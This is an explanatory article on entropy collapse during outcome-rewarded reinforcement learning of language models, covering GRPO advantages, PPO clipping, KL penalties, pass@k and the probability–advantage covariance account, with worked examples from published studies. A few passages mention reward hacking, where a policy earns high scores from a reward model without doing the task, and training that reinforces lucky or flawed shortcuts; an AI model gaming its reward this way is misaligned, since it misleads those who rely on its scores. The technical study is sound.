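# Entropy collapse in outcome-rewarded training and the fixing of early successful reasoning strategies

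## Outcome rewards, advantages and policy entropy

Outcome-rewarded training is a form of reinforcement learning for large language models in which a response earns reward only for its final result, with no separate reward for the reasoning that leads to it. A program compares the final answer to a mathematical problem with the known answer, or runs generated code against tests. Much of the literature calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers use it mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming.

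Early in outcome-rewarded training, the model's output often narrows, and repeated attempts at one problem start to resemble each other. Researchers call this entropy collapse. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that in its first runs some groups of responses to a single problem were nearly identical.

### A training step in order

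A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token.

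Many of the experiments on entropy collapse use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step, the current model first writes several responses to the same prompt, sampling each token according to its probability. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question, *DAPO* drew 16, and *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew 8. *DeepSeekMath* then scored each response with a trained reward model, while *DAPO*'s outcome-rewarded training uses a rule that gives +1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and −1 otherwise.

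The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better a response did than the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of eight responses is correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Scoring the failures −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, since the formula removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

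| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

In a group of eight responses, a single success gets the largest possible advantage. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean, so the advantages and the gradient are zero. Because such groups waste computation, *DAPO* discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Cui and colleagues also filter them out.

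Finally, gradient ascent adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in responses with positive advantage more probable and tokens in responses with negative advantage less probable. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of the sampled token lowers the total probability of the alternatives.

### One advantage for every token

The formula does not depend on a token's position in the response. *DeepSeekMath* states that, under outcome supervision, every token of an output receives that output's normalized reward as its advantage. Suppose only one of eight responses is correct, and it is 400 tokens long. Halfway through, the model drops a minus sign, then drops another that happens to cancel the first error. All 400 tokens get an advantage of +2.65, so the two errors get the same advantage as the steps that solved the problem.

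A token's weight can still vary with the length of its response. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so each token in a long response gets less weight. *DAPO* instead averages over all the tokens in the group together. Neither weighting depends on whether a step is valid.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a response with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. In three models tested before any further reinforcement learning, flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the responses, so its mistakes affect this range. This is a real concern because the paper also found that several smaller or specialised judges overreact to trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

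The validity of reasoning can also be tested without a judge. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took correct responses from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, kept the first 90% of the thinking and had the model generate the rest again. Some of the new endings were wrong, which suggests that the original reasoning had not settled the answer and that the model had partly guessed. A substantial fraction of incorrect responses contained thinking on the right path to a solution, and training makes those tokens less likely.

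The shared advantage is defensible because training averages over many responses. A step that usually leads to wrong answers will appear mostly in responses with negative advantages, so its probability should fall over time. Averaging corrects for steps that are rewarded or penalised by chance, but it does not prevent the model from learning a shortcut that reaches the right answer more often than its other attempts do. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces such a shortcut as it would good reasoning.

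*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. This can distinguish sound steps from flawed ones if the scoring model can. Checking only the final answer requires no such model, and *DAPO* chose this approach because trained reward models are prone to reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without doing the task well.

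### How far one batch can move the model

Generating responses is slow, so developers often reuse a batch. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system splits the batch into mini-batches and updates the weights once for each. The first update is on-policy, meaning that it changes the same model that wrote the responses. Later updates are off-policy, because the weights have changed and the remaining responses come from a slightly older model. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, while *DAPO* made 16.

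The importance ratio keeps track of the drift. It is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

Every ratio starts at 1. To discourage large departures from 1, GRPO borrows the clipped objective of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for reinforcement learning in general. For each token the algorithm maximizes

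min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Take a token that had probability 0.30 when the model sampled it, and let ε be 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing below 0.24. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: when other updates have dragged a token with positive advantage down to 0.20, the gradient still pushes it back up. Under a single on-policy update the ratios are all 1 and clipping has no effect.

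The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move a token's probability further but does not bound the probability ratio itself. All tokens share the same weights, so gradients from other tokens can still push a token's ratio past the clipping limit.

The customary ε of 0.2 comes from small-scale tests by Schulman and colleagues, who compared values on seven simulated robotics tasks using a policy network with two layers of 64 units. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. An ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82, higher than 0.1 or 0.3, while training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Researchers then used the same value to train language models. *DAPO* later gave the lower and upper limits separate values, ε_low and ε_high, and raised only ε_high, a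 change known as clip-higher.

A second restraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. For p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 0.28 and KL(q‖p) is 0.59. The original GRPO objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the model in training and a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* set the multiple to 0.04. The importance ratio makes a different comparison, between the current model and the policy that generated the current batch. *DAPO* drops the divergence term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting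 point, and Cui and colleagues set the multiple to zero by default. Without the term, no explicit penalty keeps the model near its original distribution.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over the vocabulary and the natural logarithm giving units called nats. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats. Sharpen them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and it drops to 0.11. Three equally likely tokens would have 1.10, the maximum for three, and a certain token has 0. Raising the number e to the entropy gives an effective number of choices: about 2.2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

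Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over the token positions in generated responses. Cui and colleagues compute it at each step on a batch of training prompts, and a typical entropy curve plots this running average. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall to near zero early in training. In the opposite failure, entropy explosion, the average climbs until the text becomes incoherent.

### avg@k and pass@k

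Two measures of accuracy, avg@k and pass@k, recur alongside entropy. Avg@k (some papers write mean@k) is the average accuracy over k sampled responses per problem, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. If a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, its avg@8 and pass@8 are both 50%. Another model might have a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, which gives it the same expected avg@8 but an expected pass@8 of 99.6%. A model whose responses become less varied can therefore gain in avg@k while its pass@k stays flat or falls. Researchers often read pass@k as a sign of how much a model can still discover by sampling.

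To estimate pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) draws n ≥ k responses, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random choice of k from the n includes a success: 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in eight, pass@4 is 0.50. Plugging the raw success rate of 1/8 into 1 − (1 − p)^4 gives only 0.41, an underestimate of the kind the paper warns about. Both measures depend only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a solved problem.

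### Token entropy is not diversity of strategies

A strategy is a recognisable way of approaching a problem, such as using algebra, checking cases or guessing from the format of the answer. Many different token sequences can carry out the same strategy. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition for mathematics, in which two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their tools, problem setup or viewpoint (for example, coordinates versus classical geometry). Human annotators who applied the definition to 80 pairs of solutions agreed on 80% of them, so the category is usable, but some cases are unclear.

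Average token entropy does not reliably show how varied a model's strategies are. Suppose a model chooses between algebra and case checking with equal probability at its first token, then writes 499 more tokens with complete certainty. The first token contributes 0.69 nats and the rest contribute nothing, so the average over the response is 0.0014 nats per token, which would look like total collapse on a plot. Conversely, a model that always uses algebra but varies freely between "let x be", "suppose x is" and "write x for" has higher token entropy but only one strategy.

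*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that in real training runs, a fall in token entropy can mislead practitioners into thinking that exploration has declined. Tokens that carry out routine work vastly outnumber those that set a direction, so they dominate the average entropy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that token entropy can also stay high because a model chooses at random among locally plausible tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. According to the same paper, measuring the entropy of whole responses doesn't solve this problem, because invalid responses far outnumber valid ones and most of the spread can lie among them.

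Entropy tracks variety of wording, which can differ from variety of method. Jin and colleagues trained one model under four entropy settings and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between its entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in its answers. When Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the method, two standard diversity metrics, one based on word pairs and one on embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), scored the reworded pairs as more different than pairs that used different methods. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) similarly objects that token-level remedies for collapse cannot distinguish two phrasings of one idea from two ideas.

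Cui and colleagues trace the fall in policy entropy under outcome rewards to a positive covariance between a token's current probability and the advantage it receives. An entropy curve bears directly on why entropy falls. Whether the fall fixes in place the strategies that earned reward first, including flawed ones, is a separate question, and answering it requires reading the solutions and counting the methods in them.

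## How quickly entropy falls, and what performance does meanwhile

Cui and colleagues measured how fast entropy falls during outcome-rewarded training on mathematics and programming tasks. They trained 11 open models from four families: five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, three Mistral models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-Math-7B. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The objective had no entropy bonus or KL penalty, so no term directly rewarded varied output.

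In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on the validation problems rose quickly and then levelled off. The table gives the average over the 11 models, as a share of the total change over 2,400 gradient steps.

| Gradient steps | Share of entropy loss | Share of accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 73% | 76% |
| 201–800 | 21% | 17% |
| 801–2,400 | 6% | 7% |

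Between steps 200 and 800, entropy fell at about a tenth of its initial rate, and after step 800 at about a hundredth. Only about 7% of the improvement in performance came in the last two thirds of training.

How many steps the fall takes depends heavily on the setup, so counts from different papers are hard to compare. Cui and colleagues generated 4,096 responses per batch. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, generated 256 and used a higher learning rate. The entropy of their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at about 0.25 nats, and most of the fall came within 50 steps. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy under GRPO was mostly gone after about 175 steps. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of an agent that uses a search tool fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over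 250 steps. This is a single run, but it shows that entropy doesn't always drop suddenly early in training.

### Accuracy as a function of entropy

Since the two curves flatten together, Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy directly against entropy. They found that one formula described each of their runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is validation accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. The effective number of choices per token is exp(H), so in this formula accuracy falls linearly as that number rises. At zero entropy that number is 1, and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

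Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.8. The formula then gives an accuracy of 25.3% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 39.5% at 0.3 nats, 46.8% at 0.1 nats, and 50% at zero. Halving entropy from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 14.2 points, while removing the last 0.1 adds only 3.2. A run that has reached 0.1 nats therefore has little left to gain, however long it continues.

Accuracy rises at a rate of a·exp(H) per unit of entropy lost, which approaches a as entropy nears zero. The model could reach an accuracy of b only if exp(H) were zero, which is impossible, but a and b together set the ceiling on accuracy. Across the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Cui and colleagues expect larger models to gain more accuracy per unit of entropy and to reach higher ceilings. They propose estimating a large model's constants from runs on smaller models in the same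 family, which would predict its final accuracy without training it.

Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve when trained with each of three algorithms that compute advantages differently. Changing the training data changed the constants, so they seem to depend more on the model and its data than on the algorithm. The formula also fitted Qwen2.5 models that had already been instruction-tuned.

To test the formula's forecasts, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b on the first 36 training steps of their Qwen2.5 runs, about 15% of the total, and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.9% for mathematics and 1.2% for code. For the final step alone, it was 0.5% for mathematics and 1.9% for code.

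These errors are small, but the test was easier than it sounds. In the 11-model average, 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first twelfth of training. If the Qwen2.5 runs were typical, less than a quarter of the gain was left to predict after the first 15%. The formula also has no term for time, so forecasting accuracy at a particular later step requires knowing the entropy at that step. Only the ceiling can be computed in advance, by assuming that entropy will end at zero. Finally, exp(H) is close to 1 + H when H is small, so the curve is nearly straight at low entropy, and a good fit there is weak evidence that the relationship is exponential rather than linear.

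A larger problem is that any two quantities that change quickly and then level off will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, so the fit cannot show whether accuracy rises because entropy falls or whether training causes both. Cui and colleagues claim the relationship only for training that does not intervene on entropy. They add that it may not be universal, since entropy had behaved differently in projects that started from other models or trained on responses the current policy did not generate.

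### Improvement without a loss of entropy

Before training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Jin and colleagues measured its entropy at 0.366 nats on responses to 1,000 training prompts. They then trained it with an entropy bonus whose strength adapted to keep entropy near that value. Entropy fell sharply at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around the target, while accuracy kept rising. Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for reward, but if that were literally true, a model that kept its entropy would not improve.

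The table compares this run with ordinary GRPO. The mathematics figures are averages over five tests, including AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The table's other two tests cover programming and instruction following.

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy (nats) | 0.366 | 0.018 | 0.309 |
| AIME 2024, avg@64 | 10.0% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Mathematics, avg@64 | 20.4% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
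| Mathematics, pass@64 | 68.4% | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| Other tests, avg@64 | 13.2% | 21.1% | 18.0% |

When Jin and colleagues intervened to hold entropy near its starting value, average accuracy in mathematics more than doubled. Under Cui and colleagues' formula, accuracy should have stayed about the same, and some of the early gains should have been lost as entropy recovered from its first dip. The result contradicts the idea that a model can improve only by losing entropy, but it doesn't contradict the formula itself, which applies only to training without such interventions.

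The experiment is much weaker evidence that holding entropy up produces a better model. The gain on AIME 2024 is less than one extra problem per attempt at the 30. Jin and colleagues also used one of the five mathematics tests, AIME 2025, to choose which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to evaluate. The average on the other four is 52.0% with entropy held up and 52.5% without. Programming accuracy was 6.3% with entropy held up, against 12.4% for ordinary GRPO. A second run with a lower entropy target of 0.2 nats averaged 43.1% in mathematics, below both runs in the table. The experiment shows that a model can keep most of its entropy and match the usual improvement in mathematics, but any advantage beyond that is uncertain.

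Cui and colleagues also argue that improvement stops when entropy nears zero, a separate claim with more support. Once a model is nearly deterministic, its responses to a problem tend to be all correct or all incorrect, so more groups have zero advantages. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, GRPO's test score levelled off at about the step where its entropy neared zero, while a variant that held entropy stable kept improving.

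*Internalize the Temperature* (2026) tested the claim more directly by raising entropy again partway through a run. Its baseline used *DAPO*'s method to train the base versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Entropy dropped early and stayed low, and reward rose more and more slowly. The paper then trained the model on its own output distribution in a way that restored entropy, and resumed the original training. With the larger model, reward climbed higher than in the baseline. The extra round of learning may have changed more than entropy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy, but it suggests that the baseline had not simply reached the limit of the model's ability.

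When entropy falls may matter too. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that runs with low entropy throughout perform worse, while runs whose entropy differs only in the last few steps perform about equally well. Final entropy alone can therefore be misleading, because a model that loses its entropy at the end has already had most of the benefit of varied sampling.

Other results count against a simple link between entropy and accuracy. Cui and colleagues used their own methods to set entropy at different levels and saw no relationship between the level and performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved performance, and treats it as an open question whether there is a direct causal link. Entropy can fall during learning, as the model drops tokens that lead to wrong answers, but a fall can also cut learning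 short, and the entropy curve looks much the same in either case.

Accuracy also doesn't show that training can make a model's confidence a poorer guide to correctness. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap. The effect was stronger when they pushed entropy down further and weaker when they added an entropy bonus. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became more confident and less well calibrated under GRPO.

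### Updates per batch

Jin and colleagues next varied the number of updates per batch, which also changed how many were off-policy, and kept the learning rate and clipping limits the same.

| Model | Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
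| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 0.136 | 26.0% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 0.050 | 22.3% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 0.038 | 21.4% | 57.4% |

More updates made entropy fall faster in both models and raised reward on the training problems. On the test problems, Qwen's average accuracy rose by less than a point while its pass@64 fell by three points, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Llama's average accuracy fell by more than four points, but its pass@64 rose. The accuracies come from the checkpoint that did best on a validation test, while Qwen's entropies come from the final step, so figures in the same row may come from different points in training.

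When Jin and colleagues used clip-higher, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates per batch. Extra updates seem to amplify whichever change in entropy is already under way, rather than always lowering it.

Xu and colleagues got a different result on the same Qwen model. They compared eight updates per batch with a single on-policy update, and the two entropy curves were nearly identical. But they used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ for the single update and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for each of the eight, a ratio of the square root of eight, so the larger on-policy updates partly made up for there being fewer of them. Entropy may depend more on how far the weights move per batch than on the age of the responses, which could explain both papers' results. Jin and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these two effects, because at a fixed learning rate four updates can move the weights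 further than one. Xu and colleagues' results still show that making every update on-policy does not by itself prevent collapse.

### Variety in the training problems

Entropy also falls faster when the training problems are less varied. Jin and colleagues sorted about 17,000 mathematics problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity and built smaller training sets from the largest clusters. The smallest set had 616 problems from only nine clusters. They compared these sets with random sets of the same sizes drawn from the full collection. All these runs made one update per batch.

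| Training problems | Selection | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, avg@64 | Mathematics, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 | Full set | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 1,246 | Largest clusters | 0.086 | 44.0% | 72.0% |
| 1,246 | Random | 0.090 | 44.1% | 75.1% |
| 616 | Largest clusters | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| 616 | Random | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |

With 1,246 problems, about 7% of the full collection, entropy ended only moderately lower, but with 616 it dropped below 0.03, so the fall was not proportional to the size of the set. At four of the five sizes tested, the clustered set ended with lower entropy than the random one, though mostly by small margins. Repetition could explain part of the effect of size, because over the same number of steps, training repeats each problem in a set of 616 about 28 times as often as each problem in the full collection.

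Jin and colleagues emphasise that a model trained on roughly 600 problems can perform as well as one trained on 17,000. In their results, this is true of the clustered set on avg@64, but the same model's pass@64 was almost five points lower than with the full collection. The random set of 616 did worse on both measures. Models trained on the two small sets ended with almost the same entropy but were four points apart in average accuracy, so entropy did not reflect how the choice of problems affected accuracy.

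Entropy also falls most on material that resembles the training data. Jin and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty about the words in test prompts rather than in its own responses. After training on mathematics, this uncertainty had fallen further for AIME 2024 than for an instruction-following test, and Llama showed the same pattern.

### Newer models and models with earlier training

Several papers from 2026 find the early fall in newer models. It occurs in the Qwen3 runs of *Internalize the Temperature*, and *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model behaves much like Qwen2.5. The fall can also occur under methods designed to prevent collapse. *PAEC* (2026) compared GRPO with three such methods, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and entropy dropped quickly at the start of all four runs.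 The curves separated only later, when entropy kept falling to a very low level under GRPO and settled at a moderate level under *PAEC*'s own method.

Results vary more among models that have already had further training. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Its training dynamics differed significantly from those of the Qwen models. Another model, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, repeatedly broke down under ordinary GRPO, even after additional data filtering and tuning. A curve measured on base models may therefore be a poor guide to a model that already reasons at length.

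Heavy supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can make accuracy fall during later reinforcement learning instead of rising as usual. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) started GRPO from models with different amounts of this fine-tuning. With groups of eight responses, the paper identifies a critical success rate of 8.3%, at which half of all groups contain no correct response and so provide no gradient. The most heavily fine-tuned version of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters started above this rate but dropped below it early in GRPO, as its entropy collapsed. The paper attributes the decline mainly to correct solutions becoming rarer in the model's samples, since the model could still sometimes solve most of the problems it had been able to solve before. Versions of a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters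 started with success rates of 35% to 41%, far enough above the threshold to avoid this failure.

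## Why probability–advantage covariance lowers entropy

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Cui and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model of training, entropy falls when tokens that are already probable also get the higher advantages, and rises when improbable tokens get them. They credit Liu (2025) with the central lemma and one of the two theorems that follow from it.

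The simplified model is a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every token in every context. A context is the prompt plus the text generated so far. Changing one logit therefore affects only one context. A real language model computes all its logits from shared weights, so an update in one context also affects others.

### From logits to entropy

In a given context, let p_a be the probability of token a and z_a its logit. Raising one logit increases that token's probability and takes the difference from all the other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The softmax function gives the exact rate:

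∂p_a/∂z_b = p_a (1[a = b] − p_b)

where 1[a = b] is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the entropy H = −Σ p ln p and substituting this rate gives

∂H/∂z_b = −p_b (ln p_b + H)

For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately the sum, over the vocabulary, of each logit's change times this rate:

ΔH ≈ −Σ p_b (ln p_b + H) Δz_b

The average of ln p under the policy is −H, so ln p_b + H is the amount by which a token's log-probability exceeds the average. To compute a covariance, one multiplies the deviations of two quantities from their means and averages the products, here weighting each token by its probability. The sum above is therefore a covariance:

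ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

This is the entropy-change lemma. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) uses the same expression but subtracts the average logit change. The subtraction does not affect the result because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The rate ∂H/∂z_b also gives "probable" an exact meaning. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* studies a change to one logit and finds that whether entropy rises or falls depends on the sign of p(H + ln p). Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of choices. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the effective number is 2.2 and the threshold is 0.45, so only the first token counts as probable. In a flatter context, where one token has probability 0.3 and seven others have 0.1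 each, the effective number is 7.2 and the threshold drops to 0.14, so raising the logit of the 0.3 token lowers entropy.

### From advantages to logits

The lemma holds for any change in the logits, whatever caused it. To connect it to rewards, Cui and Liu work out how each of two training algorithms changes the logits. Averaged over all the tokens the model might sample in a context, plain policy gradient gives

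Δz_a = η · p_a · A_a

where η is the learning rate and A_a is the advantage of token a. The formula assumes that the average advantage in the context is zero; if it isn't, the same formula holds once the average has been subtracted. The factor p_a appears because the model samples probable tokens more often. Substituting this change into the lemma gives the theorem for policy gradient:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, p · A)

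Natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how much it alters the model's output distribution. In the tabular model, the rescaling cancels the factor p_a and leaves Δz_a = η · A_a. The theorem for natural policy gradient, which Liu derived, is therefore simpler:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, A)

Developers rarely train language models with natural policy gradient because its second-order calculations take too long, according to Cui and colleagues. They still use its covariance in their own methods for PPO-style training, reasoning that both algorithms limit how far the distribution moves in one update.

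*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* derives the policy-gradient result differently. It computes the dot product of two directions of change in the logits, one that increases reward and one that increases entropy. If the dot product is negative, an update that increases reward also lowers entropy.

All these results are first-order approximations, which hold for small updates. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restates the natural-gradient theorem for whole responses, with an explicit error term that grows with the square of the update size.

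### An example with three tokens

Suppose training uses natural policy gradient and the token probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Subtracting the mean reward turns the rewards into advantages without affecting the covariance.

The most likely token's log-probability of −0.357 exceeds the average of −0.802 by 0.445. If that token is rewarded, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.445, or about +0.31, so entropy falls. The least likely token's log-probability of −2.303 is 1.501 below the average. If that token is rewarded instead, the covariance is 0.1 × −1.501, or about −0.15, so entropy rises. Replacing the reward with a penalty of −1 reverses the sign of each covariance.

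The table covers all four cases with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column comes from updating the logits and recomputing the entropy in full.

| Token and reward | Covariance | Predicted entropy change | Exact entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest (0.7), +1 | +0.31 | −0.0312 | −0.0315 |
| Likeliest (0.7), −1 | −0.31 | +0.0312 | +0.0307 |
| Rarest (0.1), +1 | −0.15 | +0.0150 | +0.0151 |
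| Rarest (0.1), −1 | +0.15 | −0.0150 | −0.0148 |

The predictions are within 2% of the exact values, so the first-order approximation loses little accuracy at this step size. Penalising a rare token lowers entropy, just as rewarding a likely one does. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, call these two cases suppression and exploitation. They describe collapse as a state in which suppression and exploitation consistently outweigh exploration (rewarding rare tokens) and error correction (penalising likely ones). When they intervened on each group of tokens during training, entropy changed in line with this account.

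Rewarding a rare token raises entropy only at first. If training keeps raising the logit of the third token in the example, entropy climbs from 0.80 nats to a peak of 0.99 nats when the token's probability reaches about 0.37. After that, the token is above the threshold and each further reward lowers entropy. Even when training turns up a better answer, entropy will therefore fall once the model has adopted it.

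Under plain policy gradient, the extra factor of p shrinks the covariances to +0.099 for a reward on the most likely token and −0.032 for a reward on the rarest. The first is about three times the second in magnitude, compared with twice under natural policy gradient, because the model seldom samples the rare token and so seldom reinforces it.

### One sample at a time

The theorems average over every token the model could have chosen, but at each position in a response it samples only one. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the logit update for a single sampled token y:

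Δz_v = η · A · (1[v = y] − p_v)

A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, with the most probable of them falling the most. The table applies the lemma to this update for each of the three tokens, with an advantage of +1.

| Sampled token | Entropy change, per unit of η | Chance of sampling it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.141 | 0.7 | −0.099 |
| 0.2 | +0.332 | 0.2 | +0.066 |
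| 0.1 | +0.321 | 0.1 | +0.032 |

Apart from rounding, the products sum to zero. The most likely token is sampled most often, but each sample of it lowers entropy by less than half as much as a sample of either other token would raise it. If every token got the same advantage, the average effect on entropy would be zero to first order. Entropy falls on average only when more probable tokens tend to get higher advantages.

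The threshold of exp(−H) is also only a guide for the single-sample update. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.39, so the 0.4 token counts as probable. But sampling and rewarding it raises entropy slightly, because the update also lowers the probability of the 0.5 token and brings the two probabilities closer together.

Jin and colleagues explain collapse differently. They argue that because the model samples probable tokens most often, positive advantages mainly raise the probability of tokens that are already dominant, and negative advantages mainly lower it. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with only the non-negative advantages and once with only the non-positive ones. Final entropy was 0.015 nats in the first run and 0.884 in the second, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern.

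The experiments show that positive advantages drive the collapse in practice, but sampling frequency cannot be the whole reason, because its effect cancels in the table above. The theorems also don't predict such a large gap. For any one prompt, the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses sum to one, so making correct responses more probable is the same as making incorrect ones less probable. Averaged over many fresh samples, training only on correct responses should therefore push the model in the same direction as training only on incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch and clipped the importance ratios, which the theorems don't account for. These features of the training may well explain the gap, and clipping has its own effect on entropy.

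### Why the covariance is usually positive

A pretrained model's more probable answers are more often right, as Jin and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding correct responses therefore reinforces, on average, responses that were already more probable. Cui and colleagues describe the model's confidence as well calibrated early in training, so reinforcing its confident answers is mostly safe but lowers entropy.

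The relationship should be strongest on easy prompts. The three tokens in the example can stand for three complete answers to a problem. On an easy problem, the correct answer is probably the most probable of the three, as in the case with a covariance of +0.31. On a hard problem, it may be the least probable, which gives −0.15. Across many hard problems, the correct answer is only sometimes the most probable, so the positive and negative values partly cancel.

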